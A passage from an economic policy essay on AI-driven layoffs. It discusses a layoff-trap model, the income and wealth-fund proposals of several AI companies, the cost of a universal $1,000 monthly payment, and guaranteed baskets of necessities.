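The survey also leaves out ways to make necessities cheaper. It covers taxes, payments and ownership, but not free services, housing rules or competition policy. The model has only one final product, so it cannot show bread becoming cheaper while rent rises, and it includes neither land nor energy. The survey is therefore useful for deciding how to raise and distribute money, but it is little help in working out what that money would buy.

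### Why a basic income would not slow layoffs

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that competing firms may replace more workers than is good even for the firms themselves. A firm that lays off a worker keeps all of the saved wages, while other firms lose most of the sales when that worker spends less.

Suppose a worker earns \$100 a day and AI can do the job for \$30, which saves \$70. Displaced workers replace 30% of their lost pay from other sources, and workers spend half of their income on products from this group of firms. Each layoff therefore costs the group \$35 in sales. If there are ten firms, the one that made the layoff loses only \$3.50. In general, a firm automates the fraction $\alpha$ of its jobs, while the fraction $\alpha^*$ would give the firms the highest combined profit:

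$$\alpha = \frac{s - \ell/N}{k} \qquad\qquad \alpha^* = \frac{s - \ell}{k}$$

Here $s$ is the saving per job, $\ell$ is the group's lost sales, $N$ is the number of firms and $k$ measures how quickly jobs become harder to automate. The table uses $k = 100$.

| Policy | Group's lost sales per layoff | Jobs firms automate | Jobs that would maximize joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $35 | 66.5% | 35% |
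| Basic income for everyone | $35 | 66.5% | 35% |
| Payments that replace 80% of displaced workers' pay | $10 | 69% | 60% |
| Tax of $31.50 per automated job | $35 | 35% | 35% |

A basic income raises every firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm lays anyone off, so it doesn't change the decision to automate. Payments that people receive only if they lose their jobs do more to protect sales. In this example they slightly increase automation, but much less of that automation harms the firms. Only the tax makes each firm bear the full cost of its decision. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that their result applies to the simple basic income in the model and shouldn't be used to judge every design. They also value a basic income for the minimum standard of living it provides.

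The basic version of the model assumes that business owners spend nothing on the products in question. Korinek and Juelfs hold that owners can replace workers as customers. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell and Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, discussed why a collapse in demand is unlikely. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that spending by owners would reduce the problem but not remove it.

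In the model, firms produce the same amount however many people they lay off, so when customers have less money, prices fall until everything sells. The lower prices help anyone who still has an income, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas leave out that benefit because they add up wages and profits in dollars. Their calculation explains well why firms might regret a wave of layoffs, but it cannot show whether cheaper goods would make up for the lost wages.

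### Plans from the AI companies

The companies building AI have published their own proposals. Google DeepMind launched a publishing platform, the DeepMind Institute, in September 2026, and one of its themes is giving people a stake in AI-driven growth (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). In one of its essays, *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) judge eleven policies by how well they empower people democratically, protect their welfare and hold up in different economic scenarios, and by how practical they are to carry out. The institute describes its essays as conversation starters that don't represent Google's official view. A policy that holds up in many economic scenarios could still fail politically, as Alaska's dividend formula did.

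A separate Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, used an automated system of several AI agents to assess 24 measures. It recommends a negative income tax, supported by industrial policy for selected sectors. Under this tax, the government pays people whose income is below a certain level, and the payment shrinks as they earn more. For example, it might pay \$12,000 a year to someone with no income and reduce this by 40 cents for each dollar earned. Someone who earns \$15,000 would get \$6,000, and the payment would end at \$30,000. A basic income of \$12,000 with a 40% tax on earnings would leave both people with the same amount, but far more money would pass through the treasury.

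OpenAI's April 2026 proposals include higher taxes on companies and on large capital gains, and a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies and in firms that use AI. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, objects that OpenAI doesn't specify where the fund's money would come from. It also cites Cato Institute research linking higher corporate taxes to less spending on research and fewer patents. That is a serious drawback while most people can live on wages, but if nearly all income came from machines, a government that didn't tax or own them would have almost nothing to pay out.

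Anthropic (2026) bases its framework on the unemployment rate, which was 4.3% when the company published it in June, according to Fortune (2026).

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for every American, insurance against lower wages, easier entry to licensed jobs |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, then monthly payments for food, housing and health care |
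| Higher than ever before | Possibly a basic income, a public fund or shares in AI companies, paid for by new taxes |

At the highest level, Anthropic names possibilities but says it is not ready to advocate any. At the middle level, it would also support rules that slow layoffs, provided they apply to every firm. That condition fits the layoff trap, in which a firm that alone holds back from layoffs loses out.

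The unemployment rate could be a poor trigger because it can fall while employers cut jobs, as it did in November 2026. Anthropic recognizes the general problem and wants governments to also watch wages, labor force participation and labor's share of income. If Congress wrote such triggers into law, help could arrive without a new vote, much as Social Security payments rise automatically.

The investment accounts would expand an existing federal program that deposits \$1,000 for each child born from 2025 through 2028. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that these accounts can hold only index funds and proposes letting them hold stakes in AI companies. If \$1,000 earned 5% a year after inflation, it would grow to about \$2,400 by a child's eighteenth birthday and could then pay about \$120 a year. An account that paid \$12,000 a year would need a first deposit of about \$100,000.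 Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts won't cushion job losses that happen soon.

Anthropic's framework does contain one measure that could lower prices. It would give federal money to states that recognize one another's occupational licenses or shorten the path to qualification. About 24% of American workers hold a certification or license, and Anthropic cites evidence that licensing rules raise prices. The proposal would keep the rules on what licensed workers may do and who supervises them. It might produce more nurses, but it wouldn't let a nurse with an accurate AI system provide care that the law reserves for doctors.

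Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), an earlier list of ideas, includes faster permits for data centers, power plants and transmission lines. New power plants typically wait four to six years for permission to connect to the grid, and with state reviews, a new transmission line can take ten years or more to build. Faster permits would expand the electricity supply, but households would get cheaper electricity only if the new plants produced more than the new data centers used. Anthropic has also promised to cover electricity price increases tied to its own data centers, which protects households only from that company's share of the increases. Neither the list nor the framework proposes making homes easier to build.

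Free Systems argues that plans of this kind cannot work, because the people affected usually have to win a social contract from the powerful. The history of voting rights in Europe supports that view. A company's published promise can still help the people affected, who can quote it when the company lobbies against a tax.

### \$1,000 a month for every adult

The United States has about 270 million adults, so paying each of them \$1,000 a month would cost \$3.24 trillion a year, about a tenth of the country's output. The table shows what happens if necessities become cheaper and the government reduces the payment to buy the same amount as before. The last row uses the \$2,000 basket from the first section, which includes \$800 for housing.

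| | Monthly payment | Yearly cost | Share of today's economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's prices | $1,000 | $3.24 trillion | 10% |
| All necessities cost half as much | $500 | $1.62 trillion | 5% |
| All necessities except housing cost half as much | $700 | $2.27 trillion | 7% |

If every necessity cost half as much, the government could save \$1.62 trillion a year, or it could keep paying \$1,000, which would then cover the whole basket instead of half of it. If housing stayed expensive, two fifths of the saving would be lost.

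Khosla's proposed taxes would raise almost \$1 trillion a year, enough to pay for 31% of the program at today's prices and 62% if necessities cost half as much. If the central bank kept prices from falling, the payment would have to stay at \$1,000, but higher dollar incomes would raise tax revenue, which would also make the program easier to afford.

These figures overstate the burden on taxpayers, because most adults would pay some of the money back in tax. Someone who receives \$12,000 and pays \$12,000 more in tax is no better or worse off. The net cost is the amount the government transfers from people who lose on balance to people who gain.

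Gene Sperling, who would put jobs ahead of cash payments, objects that equal dividends ignore differences in need and do nothing to create work. A surgeon with a secure job would get the same \$1,000 a month as a laid-off clerk who cares for a disabled child. If AI displaced one worker in 11, as Goldman Sachs expects, about 15.5 million Americans would need support. The government could pay each of them \$2,000 a month, enough for the whole basket, for about \$370 billion a year. Paying every adult \$1,000 a month would cost more than eight times as much.

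Targeting becomes less attractive as displacement spreads. If half of all adults had no work, paying each of them \$2,000 a month would cost \$3.24 trillion a year, the same as paying every adult \$1,000 a month. Officials would also have to decide who qualifies. Anthropic's basic-needs payments would go to people who have used up their unemployment benefits and to new workers who can document a search for a job. Such a search makes sense when there are vacancies, but it would be pointless if machines had filled them all.

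Sperling's point about jobs is harder to address with any dividend plan. Anthropic's framework partly adopts it by proposing more public money for understaffed work that is resistant to automation, and higher payments for displaced workers who take jobs such as caring for children and old people. This could also make care easier to get, because the government would pay for more carers.

### Designs that use both responses

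Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) studied several possible effects of AI on the federal budget and concluded that policies that work well across different scenarios would be especially valuable. Allowing more homes to be built is one such policy. It lowers rents even if AI displaces few people, and if AI displaces many, it also reduces the cost of supporting them. It can also stop landlords from raising rents to capture a national payment. A city could therefore loosen its limits on building before such a payment begins, and use a land tax to recover some of what landowners would still gain.

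Selling permits also combines the two responses. The AI Futures Project, a research group, proposes in its 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* that countries limit the production of robots and AI computing power, sell tradable permits and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. Growiec and colleagues treat this as a capital tax that is harder to evade, because companies pay before they build. The limit could also protect households from higher electricity bills by restricting how much power data centers demand. But it would make robots scarcer, so the goods and services they could provide would take longer to become cheap. A government that depended on the revenue might also prefer to keep permits scarce.

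The state could also promise people a basket of necessities instead of a number of dollars. It would supply some items directly, such as medicines and bus travel, and pay enough cash for the rest at current local prices. Support would then rise automatically if rents went up. Lower prices would also save the government money. If it supported 15.5 million people, a fall in rent from \$800 to \$600 a month would save it about \$37 billion a year. This would give the finance ministry a reason to oppose rules that prevent building.

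The promise would need a second part to let people share in growth. The law could set the payment at the cost of the basket or at a fixed share of capital income per person, whichever is higher. Suppose the basket costs \$2,000 a month and the share is \$800, so people receive \$2,000. If machines then cut the cost of the basket to \$1,040 while profits double, the share rises to \$1,600. People would receive that amount and have \$560 left after buying the basket. The basket would protect people during the difficult middle period in Jackson and Kanik's model, and later they would gain along with the owners of capital.

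A government short of money could still weaken this guarantee by redefining the basket, as Egypt did when it reduced the weight of a loaf. A law could make that harder by specifying the basket's contents in detail, such as the floor area of a home or the list of drugs, and by letting recipients sue if the payment no longer covers the basket.
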